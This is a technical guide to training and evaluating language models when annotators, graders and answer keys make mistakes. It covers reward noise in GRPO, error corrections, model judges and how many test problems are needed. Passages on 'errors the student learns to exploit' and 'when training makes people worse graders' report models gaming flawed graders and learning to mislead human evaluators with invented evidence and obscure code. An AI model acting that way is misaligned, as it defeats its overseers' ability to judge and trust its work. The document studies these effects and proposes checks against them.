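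The best predictor of the final results was how well a simple linear classifier could identify the correct answer from the student's internal activations. For Pythia on harmlessness, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in those results. But the students were linear classifiers added to frozen models, so a close relationship is unsurprising. The researchers didn't test mathematical reasoning, and they trained the students on fixed labels rather than rewards.

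### A test before buying labels

A developer can first test the student by having it attempt each problem in the calibration set 16 times. If it fails every attempt on most problems, final answers won't help, whoever supplies them. If it occasionally succeeds on many problems, a specialist or a strong model should read about 100 of the solutions that reach the correct answer and count those whose steps support it.

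The developer can then train a copy of the student on eight problems with trusted answers and test it on the rest of the set every 50 steps. About 300 steps cover the slowest saturation in the experiments described above. A student that saturates before step 100 and barely improves on the other problems will probably need preparation. The developer can also train a second copy, rewarding any answer the program can read, to measure how much of the gain comes from learning the format.

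He, Zuo and colleagues propose a different trial for comparing possible students. They train each model on its own majority votes and record the step at which its rewards match the correct ones less than 1% of the time. Seven models reached this point between steps 14 and 195, and those that reached it later gained more from ordinary reward training. The trial used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven on correct answers. Checking the rewards requires correct answers, although the researchers say the trial needs none. A developer could do this check on problems with trusted answers mixed into the training set.

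The most direct test uses the annotator's real mistakes. The developer trains one copy of the student on her answers to half of the calibration problems and another on the trusted answers to the same problems, then compares the two copies on the other half. With 150 test problems and one answer to each, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points could be due to chance. Averaging several answers per problem makes the comparison more precise. If the copy trained on her answers improves nearly as much as the other, her labels are probably worth buying.

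If it doesn't, the cheapest fix is to try another student with more pretraining in the subject. If no such model is available, the developer should look for reasoning traces from a stronger model and pay for further pretraining only if those aren't enough. If neither a better student nor a stronger model exists, the developer should instead pay specialists to write out their reasoning in full.

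## Training with a grader that makes mistakes

In reward training, the annotator's mistakes affect the student through its rewards. She may misjudge the student's solutions or supply a wrong reference answer that a program uses to grade every response. Some of these mistakes only slow the student's learning, while others make the student worse.

### Why J sets the direction of training

If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, an answer's expected reward is the chance that the grader accepts it. A right answer's expected reward therefore exceeds a wrong one's by J, the grader signal that the developer measured on the calibration set. GRPO compares answers within a group, so only this difference matters. It also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the average advantage of right answers exceed that of wrong answers by J/σ. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad,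 Filom and colleagues (2026) used this gap to model how p, the student's chance of answering a problem wrongly, changes during training. In the simplest version of their model, p falls at a speed proportional to:

J × p²(1 − p)² / σ

Every term except J is positive, so the student improves if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative.

Gupta and Joshi report that a language model grading answers to MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, so its J was 0.50. Suppose this grader grades a student that is right one time in ten. Out of 1,000 answers, it rewards 84 of the 100 right ones and 302 of the 900 wrong ones, so 78% of the rewarded answers are wrong.

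If a developer trained the student to imitate the rewarded answers, most of the solutions it learned from would be wrong. Reward training also uses the rejected answers. With 386 rewards per 1,000 answers, σ is 0.487, so a rewarded answer gets an advantage of +1.26 and an unrewarded one gets −0.79. The average advantage is 0.838 × 1.26 − 0.162 × 0.79 = +0.93 for right answers, which usually earn the reward, and 0.336 × 1.26 − 0.664 × 0.79 = −0.10 for wrong answers, which usually don't. On average, training therefore still shifts probability towards the right answers.

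With a perfect grader, the right answers would have an average advantage of +3.0. According to the formula, the student improves about 31% as fast as it would with that grader, rising to 51% once half of its answers are right. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the computation needed, but this estimate is too low for problems the student rarely solves.

### Random errors in grading code

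Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model, on 10,239 Python problems. They graded each answer with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs, and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They trained the model five times under each condition, for 1,410 steps, and tested it on 594 other problems with correct grading. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of those problems.

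| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The sign of J correctly predicted the direction of change in every condition. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly large for a value so close to zero. The researchers suggest that the failing student wrote longer answers, which exceeded the length limit and earned no reward. This would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

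The model also implies that errors affect only the speed of learning, so a student with a poor grader should eventually catch up. The experiment was too short to test this, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge. They also switched off GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model. With the penalty on, their analysis predicts that the student settles where the push from the rewards balances the penalty's pull toward the original model. A lower J then means lower final accuracy, however long the training lasts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with this penalty and a fixed amount of training in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model trained.

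At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. In the formula, this difference comes from σ. When the student is usually wrong, a grader that makes only false negatives gives out few rewards, so σ is small and each reward counts for more. At the student's starting accuracy, the advantage gap is 2.3 times larger with this grader than with one that makes only false positives. For a student that is right 87% of the time, the formula predicts that false negatives do more harm. An annotator grading olympiad solutions should therefore be strict at first, when most solutions are wrong.

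### Evidence that students tolerate errors

Several experiments seem to show that students can learn from very poor rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards unrelated to its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They also describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the same benchmark, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards.

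Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises and tested it on 90 others, scoring it by the average share of unit tests passed. With a set probability, they reversed the rewards for every answer in a group. The model stayed within one percentage point of its score without reversals when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%, but did much worse at 40%. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the results do not fully support the title.

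The way Plesner and colleagues added the errors helps explain this tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group reverses its advantages. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of the correct one and has the same sign. Reversing the rewards of individual answers does more damage. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, so the group should contribute nothing to the update. If each reward has a 10% chance of being reversed, at least one wrong answer earns a reward in 57% of such groups, and a single rewarded answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Reversing the whole group gives all eight answers the same reward, so the group still contributes nothing. With 10% errors, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.89 when whole groups were reversed and 0.86 when individual answers were, compared with 0.90 for correct rewards.

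They also ran the experiment on graduate science questions from GPQA. Accuracy on the Diamond subset rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct rewards and to 60.3% with rewards reversed in 30% of groups. These are single runs on 198 questions, with a margin of error of about seven points, so they can't show how much the errors reduce accuracy.

### Wrong labels that were right

Shao and colleagues also trained their student on labels that were all supposed to be wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) report that the student's accuracy came within 5% of what it reached with correct labels. The labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that an automatic checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang read 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases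 the checker failed to recognise the right answer in a different form.

To remove the correct labels, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then compared the labels with these lists using a program and a second model. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769. A hand check of 100 of the remaining labels found no correct ones. So the original set must have contained about 2,500 correct labels, far more than the eight that were enough for some Qwen students.

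Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on the AIME and 8.5 points lower on the AMC, another American competition, than a copy trained on correct labels. As a control, they rewarded another copy whenever it put an answer in the required box, whatever the answer was. This copy did at least as well as the one trained on wrong labels, so the wrong labels had apparently taught the model nothing useful beyond the format.

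The damage grew with the share of wrong labels, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. When given several attempts at each problem, the student trained on entirely wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model. Yet its training reward averaged 149% more than with correct labels, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give.

Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid, but their correction applies only to the experiment with wrong labels. Shao and colleagues' random rewards didn't use labels. Explanations for the random-reward result include a side effect of the limit on each update, the student's general ability, and test problems in its pretraining data. As evidence for the last explanation, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reproduced the rest for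 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Human mistakes in database queries

The errors described so far came from models or random numbers. Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They used BIRD, a public dataset that pairs questions about databases with reference SQL queries that people wrote. The student writes its own query and earns a reward if that query returns the same result as the reference.

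The researchers checked the queries in 600 training examples. One author proposed each correction, a second verified it, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found errors in 372 of the queries (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. Models trained on the original queries scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones, on a separate test set whose errors had also been corrected.

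This experiment comes closest to the situation of a developer with a weak annotator, because the errors are real and frequent. It also shows that large models have the same problem. However, it measures only how much worse the results are than with correct labels, and doesn't show whether training on the original queries was still better than no training.

### Why the studies disagree

The two sides partly measure different things. A student can gain a great deal over its untrained score and still end up well below what correct labels would have achieved. The share of the clean-label gain that each student kept makes the results easier to compare:

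| Experiment | Gain with errors | Gain with correct rewards | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 67.2 | 71.0 | 95% |
| Plesner and colleagues, 30% of groups reversed | 38.3 | 40.3 | 95% |
| Plesner and colleagues, 30-billion-parameter judge | 38.4 | 41.3 | 93% |
| Plesner and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter judge | 21.7 | 41.3 | 53% |
| Shao and colleagues, random rewards | 21.4 | 29.1 | 74% |
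| Rad and colleagues, J of 0.7 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 73% |

Shao and colleagues' student kept 74% of the gain when trained with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. Rad and colleagues' student kept about as much with a fairly good grader. Most of the gain on MATH-500 must therefore have come from something other than the labels, so a similar gain from training on an annotator's labels would not be evidence that those labels were good.

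This is why a format-only control matters. Lv and colleagues' student began at 4.8% on MATH-500, while Yuan and colleagues' Qwen2.5 student of the same size began at 60.2%. Much of the 67-point gain by Lv and colleagues' student therefore probably came from presenting answers in a form the checker could read. Plesner and colleagues' run with half the groups reversed is close to such a control, because the penalty for a badly formatted answer was never reversed. That run did much worse than their runs with few errors, so format alone can't explain their results.

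The kind of error matters as well. When a researcher reverses a group's rewards at random, all the wrong answers benefit equally, and the same problem will probably have correct rewards the next time it comes up. A wrong label rewards the same wrong answer every time. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, and on those problems 40% of the student's wrong answers match the label. J is 1 on the problems with correct labels and −0.4 on the others, where right answers never earn a reward. The average J is 0.58, well above zero, but training keeps pushing the student towards the wrong answer on the 30% of problems with wrong labels.

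Students also differ in how well they tolerate errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that Qwen kept its gains in mathematics when 70% of the labels were wrong, but Llama did not. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the published evidence probably overstates how much error other students can tolerate.

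### Errors the student learns to exploit

A grader's errors are systematic if they depend on some property of the response, such as its style or layout. A student can learn to produce that property, and will if doing so earns rewards more easily than solving the problem.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader for arithmetic problems accepted any response with a particular surface feature. The student's accuracy was 85.6% with correct grading, but it fell to 0.6% with one such feature and levelled off at 64.3% with another. The student did not adopt a third feature, which earned the reward only half the time. The damage depended on how often the student already produced the feature and how much more reward the feature earned than the student's usual answers.

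The same thing happens with ordinary model judges. In another experiment in the survey, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed because the student found responses that the judge wrongly accepted.

J gives little warning of this. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, so J is 0.85. Suppose also that one in a hundred wrong answers has a feature that makes the judge accept any answer containing it. If the student learns to add this feature to everything, the judge accepts every answer and J falls to zero. A calibration set with 100 wrong answers has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no example of the feature.

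Using a trusted grader for some training steps helps, but it has to be used for many of them. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, with a trusted grader on every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. Another team prevented the collapses they had seen by retraining a judge on responses it had wrongly accepted. A new search still found features that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong responses.

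### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, the training method can allow for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways of doing this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction replaces each reward r with an estimate of what a perfect grader would have given:

corrected reward = (r − false positive rate) / J

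For the judge that accepts 33.6% of wrong answers and rejects 16.2% of right ones, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.336)/0.502 = 1.32 for an accepted answer and −0.336/0.502 = −0.67 for a rejected one. Right answers then average 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1, and wrong ones average 0, as with a perfect grader. However, a small J makes the corrected rewards very large. At a J of 0.1, the rewards for accepted and rejected answers differ by 10, so a few lucky or unlucky verdicts can dominate an update.

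The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives each accepted answer a weight equal to that rate (here +0.162) and each rejected answer a weight of that rate minus one (here −0.838). On average, right answers get a weight of zero and wrong answers get −J (here −0.50). Training therefore improves the student by making wrong answers less likely, which in turn makes right answers more likely.

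Neither correction works if the developer applies it to the rewards before GRPO calculates the advantages, because that calculation cancels any fixed shift or scaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the usual advantages.

They tested the forward correction on the real errors of a program that checks final answers in mathematics. Such programs mostly make false negatives, because they fail to recognise right answers in unexpected forms. To estimate how often this happened, a small language model took a second look at a sample of the rejected answers. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

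| Student | Untrained | Program | Model judge | Program and second look | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the program's results. Without a correction, rewarding answers that the small model accepted after the program had rejected them lowered the score for three of the four students, possibly because some of those answers were wrong. A model judge used alone was the worst source of rewards for every student, and Llama scored lower after training with it than before. If a program can check the answers, developers should prefer the program to a model judge, even though the program rejects some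 right answers.

Cai and colleagues also created errors that depended on the format of the answer. The false positive rate was 20%, and the false negative rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. J was therefore at least 0.35 for every format, yet the student trained without correction fell from 20.3 to 17.6. This contradicts the prediction that a positive J is enough for the student to improve. With the forward correction, the student reached 31.9, even though the correction assumes that errors don't depend on the format.

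### Why corrections fail on wrong labels

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half of the labels replaced by the students' own wrong answers, and gave it the true error rates. It did no better than plain GRPO. Neither did four other variants of GRPO, which change how the method limits its updates or chooses its training problems. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below a student trained on correct labels. On the human errors in BIRD, students trained with the correction were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind.

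The corrections rely on average error rates, which don't capture how wrong labels concentrate errors on particular problems. If 50% of the labels are wrong, the grader accepts every right answer to some problems and none to others, rather than rejecting half of the right answers to each problem. With the backward correction, an answer that matches a wrong label even gets a larger reward than it would without the correction. To fix this, the developer would have to know which labels are wrong, and could then replace them instead of correcting the rewards.

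The mathematics test may not have tested the correction at all. Zhu and Kang list the GRPO advantage formula as a setting shared by all their mathematics runs. If they corrected the rewards before applying this formula, the correction would have cancelled out and the test would have compared GRPO with itself. However, the correction made results significantly worse on one of the BIRD models, which could have happened only by chance if it had cancelled out. Their conclusion about wrong labels is still plausible for the reason above, but another team should repeat the experiment with the correction applied where it doesn't cancel out.

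### Replacing labels during training

A student that improves on correctly labelled problems may also begin to solve mislabelled ones. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on both kinds of problem rose together early in training, then diverged as the wrong labels took effect. Their method uses this early period to find and replace the wrong labels.

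After a few passes through the data, the method replaces a problem's label with the student's current most common answer if that answer's share of the student's attempts has been rising and it has also been the most common answer over the training so far. This resembles training on the student's majority vote, but the original labels guide the student until its own answers are more reliable.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with two kinds of wrong label. Some were strings that the student was very unlikely to write. The others were wrong answers that the student had just given. Average scores on six mathematics tests, starting from 24.8 before training, were:

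| Wrong labels | Unlikely answers | With replacement | Student's own mistakes | With replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

As on the sail problem, wrong labels that the student almost never matched did less harm than labels that repeated its own mistakes. Even when the almost-never-matched labels made up 90% of the set, the student had 80 correct labels to learn from. When its own mistakes made up 90%, it ended up worse than before training. Zhu and Kang, by contrast, found that random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 were the most harmful labels and left their student below its untrained score. A student can match such a label by guessing a number, which may be why these labels did more harm than labels it never produced.

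Replacing labels helped in every row, but the size of the gain varied erratically. With the student's own mistakes as the wrong labels, the method scored higher when 50% of labels were wrong than when 30% were, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. A student trained by majority vote, with no labels, averaged 36.9, slightly more than either student trained on 50% wrong labels without replacement, so at that error rate the developer could have done without the labels.

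The researchers tested the method only on errors they added themselves. For the harder kind of error, they kept choosing new wrong answers during training, whereas an annotator's wrong label stays the same. If the student shares the annotator's misconception, its most common answer will confirm the wrong label. If the student has a stable misconception of its own, the method may replace the annotator's correct label with a wrong one.

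### Finding out which errors matter

The developer can't tell from J alone what kind of mistakes the annotator makes. To find out, the developer can give her some of the same solutions again a few weeks later, without telling her. If many of her verdicts change, much of the error is random, and training can still work as long as J is clearly above zero. If she repeats her mistakes, more grading by her won't help, and a specialist should look for what the wrongly graded solutions have in common.

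If a non-expert annotator supplies the reference answers, a specialist can help most by checking the labels most likely to be wrong. The signs that Yang and colleagues use to replace labels could identify these. When the student settles on an answer that differs from the annotator's, the specialist can decide which is right, so that the student's mistake doesn't automatically replace a correct label. If the grader is instead a program that rejects right answers, the forward correction is worth trying, provided the developer can estimate the false negative rate.

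Before a long run, the developer can also use the format-only trial suggested earlier for testing the student to test the annotator's grades. If a copy of the student trained on her grades scores about the same as the format-only copy, her grades add nothing. During the run, a specialist should grade a few dozen of the rewarded responses about every 50 steps. If the share of correct responses falls while the training reward rises, the developer should stop the run and return to an earlier version of the student.

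## Testing the trained student when few people can grade it

An annotator who couldn't label the training problems reliably can't confirm that training improved the student either, and her answers may rank students in the wrong order. Suppose she answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. Student A gets the same 60 right plus 10 that she missed, and student B gets the same 60 right plus 30 that she missed. When she and a student are both wrong on a question, they have given the same answer, because there are only two. If the developer uses her answers as the key, student A scores 90 (60 right answers and 30 shared mistakes) and student B scores 70 (60 right answers and 10 shared mistakes).

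*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if the students get everything right that the grader does. Real models don't fully meet that condition. But when the researchers used Llama-3-70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, the ranking of ten leading models changed considerably, even though 79% of those answers were right.

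### Setting problems aside and choosing comparisons

Before training starts, the developer should set aside test problems that specialists have solved and checked. The developer shouldn't use these problems to choose labels, teachers or when to stop training. If the calibration set has been used for any of these choices, it can't serve as the final test. Problems released after the base model's last update are best, since the student can't have seen them in pretraining. Zhu and Kang included two competitions held after that date for this reason.

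The trained student's score means little without other scores to compare it with. Suppose the developer gets these results:

| Student | Score on the test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained, with a good prompt | 50% |
| Trained with a reward for any readable answer | 56% |
| Trained on the annotator's labels | 57% |
| Trained on trusted answers to the same problems | 65% |

Training on the annotator's labels raised the score by seven points, but six of them probably came from learning the answer format. The last row suggests that the score would have been eight points higher without her mistakes. That run needs training problems with trusted answers, so the developer may have to compare the last two rows on a small training set. All the trained students should get the same number of training steps, and all four students should have the same limit on response length.

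The developer should also test one type of problem from outside the training domain, because bad rewards can damage abilities that the main test doesn't measure. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with uncorrected grading errors, the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Multiple-choice questions with a reliable answer key are enough for this check, and a program can grade them.

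### How many test problems

If a student answers half of 200 problems correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 points, so the 95% interval is about seven points either way. If two students are each tested on a separate set of 200 problems, the margin for the difference between them is almost ten points, because both scores are uncertain. The seven-point gain in the example could then easily be due to chance.

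Giving both students the same problems helps, because neither can benefit from an easier set. Only the problems on which they differ then matter. Suppose the untrained student solves 100 of the 200 problems and the trained one solves 114. Both solve 90, only the untrained one solves 10, and only the trained one solves 24. Write b and c for the shares that only one student solves, here 0.12 and 0.05. The margin for the difference is:

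1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / number of problems)

The margin of error is 5.6 points, so the seven-point gain is probably real. If the students were tested on separate problems, the developer would need about 600 for each student to get the same margin. Using the same problems helps less if training changes many answers both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If the students differed on 40% of the problems instead of 17%, the margin would be 8.7 points.

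A quick version of this test uses only the counts. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance if it exceeds twice the square root of the number of problems on which the students differ. Here the difference is 14 problems, which is more than 2 × √34, or about 12.

Two hundred problems are still too few to detect many reported effects. Correcting the rewards for false negatives added 1.4 to 2.4 points in Cai and colleagues' experiments, and 10% wrong labels lowered the score of Zhu and Kang's student by 1.5 points. To reduce the margin of error to 1.5 points, the developer would need about 2,900 problems if the students differ on 17% of them. At GPQA's rates, that many new problems would cost almost $600,000. Even then, the developer would detect a true difference of 1.5 points only about half the time. With 200 problems, a developer can find out whether the annotator's labels were very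 useful or very harmful, but can't reliably choose between two similar training methods.

These margins account for the choice of test problems but not the randomness of training. A second run with a different random seed shows how much of the difference comes from this randomness. Sampling several answers to each problem makes the scores steadier, though it can't make up for having few problems.

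Proofs take much more work to grade than problems with a final number. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes how mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to review AI-written proofs. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were so close to that standard that the final scores were uncertain. A developer who cares about proofs could spend most of the budget on problems with numerical answers and have two specialists grade a few dozen proofs.

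### Using a judge to stretch the experts' grades

A cheaper way to test on more problems is to have a model judge grade thousands of answers and an expert grade a random sample of them. Comparing their grades on the sample shows how much the judge inflates the score. Suppose the judge passes 62% of 5,000 answers. In a sample of 200, the judge passes 64% and the expert passes 57%. The judge's pass rate is therefore about seven points too high, and the corrected score is 62 − 7 = 55%. This is lower than the expert's 57% because the judge passed a slightly larger share of the sample than of the other answers.

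Dorner and colleagues studied how many expert grades this can save. The best version of the method gives the judge's grades more or less weight according to how well they match the expert's. With unlimited judge grades, it multiplies the value of each expert grade by:

gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's. The researchers prove that ρ² is at most 0.5, and the gain at most 2, if the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time but no more often than the student is right. So 200 expert grades are worth at most 400, however many answers the judge grades.

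For example, suppose the student gets 800 of 1,000 answers right. The judge rejects 100 of the right answers and accepts 100 of the 200 wrong ones, so it agrees with the expert 80% of the time. But half of its 200 rejections are mistakes, so they don't reliably show where the student failed. The correlation between the judge's grades and the expert's is 0.375 and the gain is 1.16, so 200 expert grades combined with the judge's grades are worth about 233 expert grades alone.

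A grader who passed every answer would also agree with the expert 80% of the time, and the limit applies to any judge that agrees with the expert no more often than that. If the student is usually wrong, the same argument applies with a grader who fails every answer. The proof also covers human graders, so replacing the judge with an annotator doesn't avoid the limit.

The most useful way around the limit is to make judging easier than solving. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the student raises the limit from 2 to 4. For example, the judge that compared GPT-4o's legal answers with an official answer agreed with human raters on 88.3% of them, while GPT-4o was right on 72%. The formula gives a gain of 2.3 for that judge. On MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain was almost always below 2 and often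 much lower. The clear exception was when the best models of the time judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B.

The proof also assumes that the expert grades a random sample and that the developer knows nothing about how the judge errs. Sampling separately from different groups of problems rarely helped much in the researchers' tests. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) addresses the second assumption and proves that justified knowledge about the judge reduces the uncertainty further. A developer might know that answers with higher judge scores are never worse on average. If the developer is wrong about this, the corrected score may be wrong too.

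*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used simulations to compare ways of correcting the judge's pass rate. The uncorrected rate usually gave misleading intervals. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J was valid but very imprecise with weak judges. When the judge graded 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers correctly, this simple correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from the best methods. The weighted method that Dorner and colleagues analysed was among the best, so it is a good choice for a developer with a weak judge.

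Sometimes the developer only needs to know whether the student fails less often than some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts this limit into a limit on the share of answers the judge may flag as wrong. Suppose the failure limit is 10%, and the judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If a student fails exactly 10% of the time, the judge should flag 0.2 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.1 = 26% of its answers. To pass, the student needs a flagged share clearly below 26%, with some allowance for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

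Judges may help less in comparing two students on the same problems than in scoring one student. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that this depends on how strongly the judge's errors on the two students' answers are correlated. In the example with 200 problems, the students' results have a correlation of 0.67. A judge that doubles the value of expert grades for scoring one student increases it by only about a third for the comparison if its errors are uncorrelated, but still doubles it if they are as strongly correlated as the results. The expert must also grade answers from both students, because the judge may grade one more leniently than the other.

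### When training makes people worse graders

A student trained on an annotator's approval may learn to persuade the annotator. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to a question about a story from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

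The researchers trained the first model with a reward model that predicted human judgments, once using judgments of arguments about these stories and once using general votes on chatbot replies. The second model earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest available tests. This reward imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

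The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had 3 minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had 10 minutes per program. They judged answers to 250 questions on each task without knowing whether the model had written each answer before or after training.

| Training | Rise in approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
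| Stories, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. After the models were trained on judgments of arguments, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become careless.

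The trained models had learned to make their mistakes harder to find. On the stories, they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. On the programming task, they wrote code that people struggled to read, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correct rewards instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less, which is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

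The evaluators lacked time rather than knowledge, so the figures don't show how often an annotator would approve a false olympiad proof. The models are also old. But the survey by Gupta and Joshi describes similar effects in later work with automatic graders. In one experiment, a student trained with GRPO learned to get higher scores from a model that graded each step of its solutions. When the researchers rephrased the student's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from wording.

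A developer can borrow this idea by having a second model rewrite both students' solutions in the same plain style. The annotator then grades the originals and the rewritten versions on different days. If the trained student's advantage mostly disappears in the rewritten versions, its style was probably influencing her grades. A specialist should check some of the rewritten solutions, because the second model may correct mistakes or add new ones.

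### Errors in the test key

Specialist answers are safer than an annotator's approval, but they also contain errors. FrontierMath is an extreme case because its problems, all written and vetted by expert mathematicians, can take a researcher hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked them, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. These included 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier.

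The ranking of models stayed similar after the correction, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But a flawed answer key can still hide improvement, because a student that learns to solve a problem gets no credit if the key's answer is wrong.

The program or model that compares answers with the key can also make mistakes. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, five versions of OpenAI's models had in fact solved that problem. In a set of about 50 problems, one problem is worth about two percentage points.

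*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examined both kinds of error in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems. A mathematician reviewed the problems twice, edited 647 and marked 247 as unsuitable for automatic grading, for example because they asked for a proof or lacked a picture. Two model judges, Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini, then graded five leading models on the remaining problems. Under GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge's scores ranged from 12 points below GPT-5 mini's to about four points above, depending on the model.

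Two mathematicians examined 100 of GPT-5's answers on which the judges disagreed. Fourteen involved errors in the problems or the key that the earlier checks had missed. In one, the task was to find all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed only four pairs, all made from 1, 2 and 3. But 9 and 2 also work, because 85 is divisible by 17, and GPT-5 had given a general rule that included them. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it had been instructed to trust the key. In the disagreements without such errors, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it failed to recognise that two forms of an answer were equivalent.

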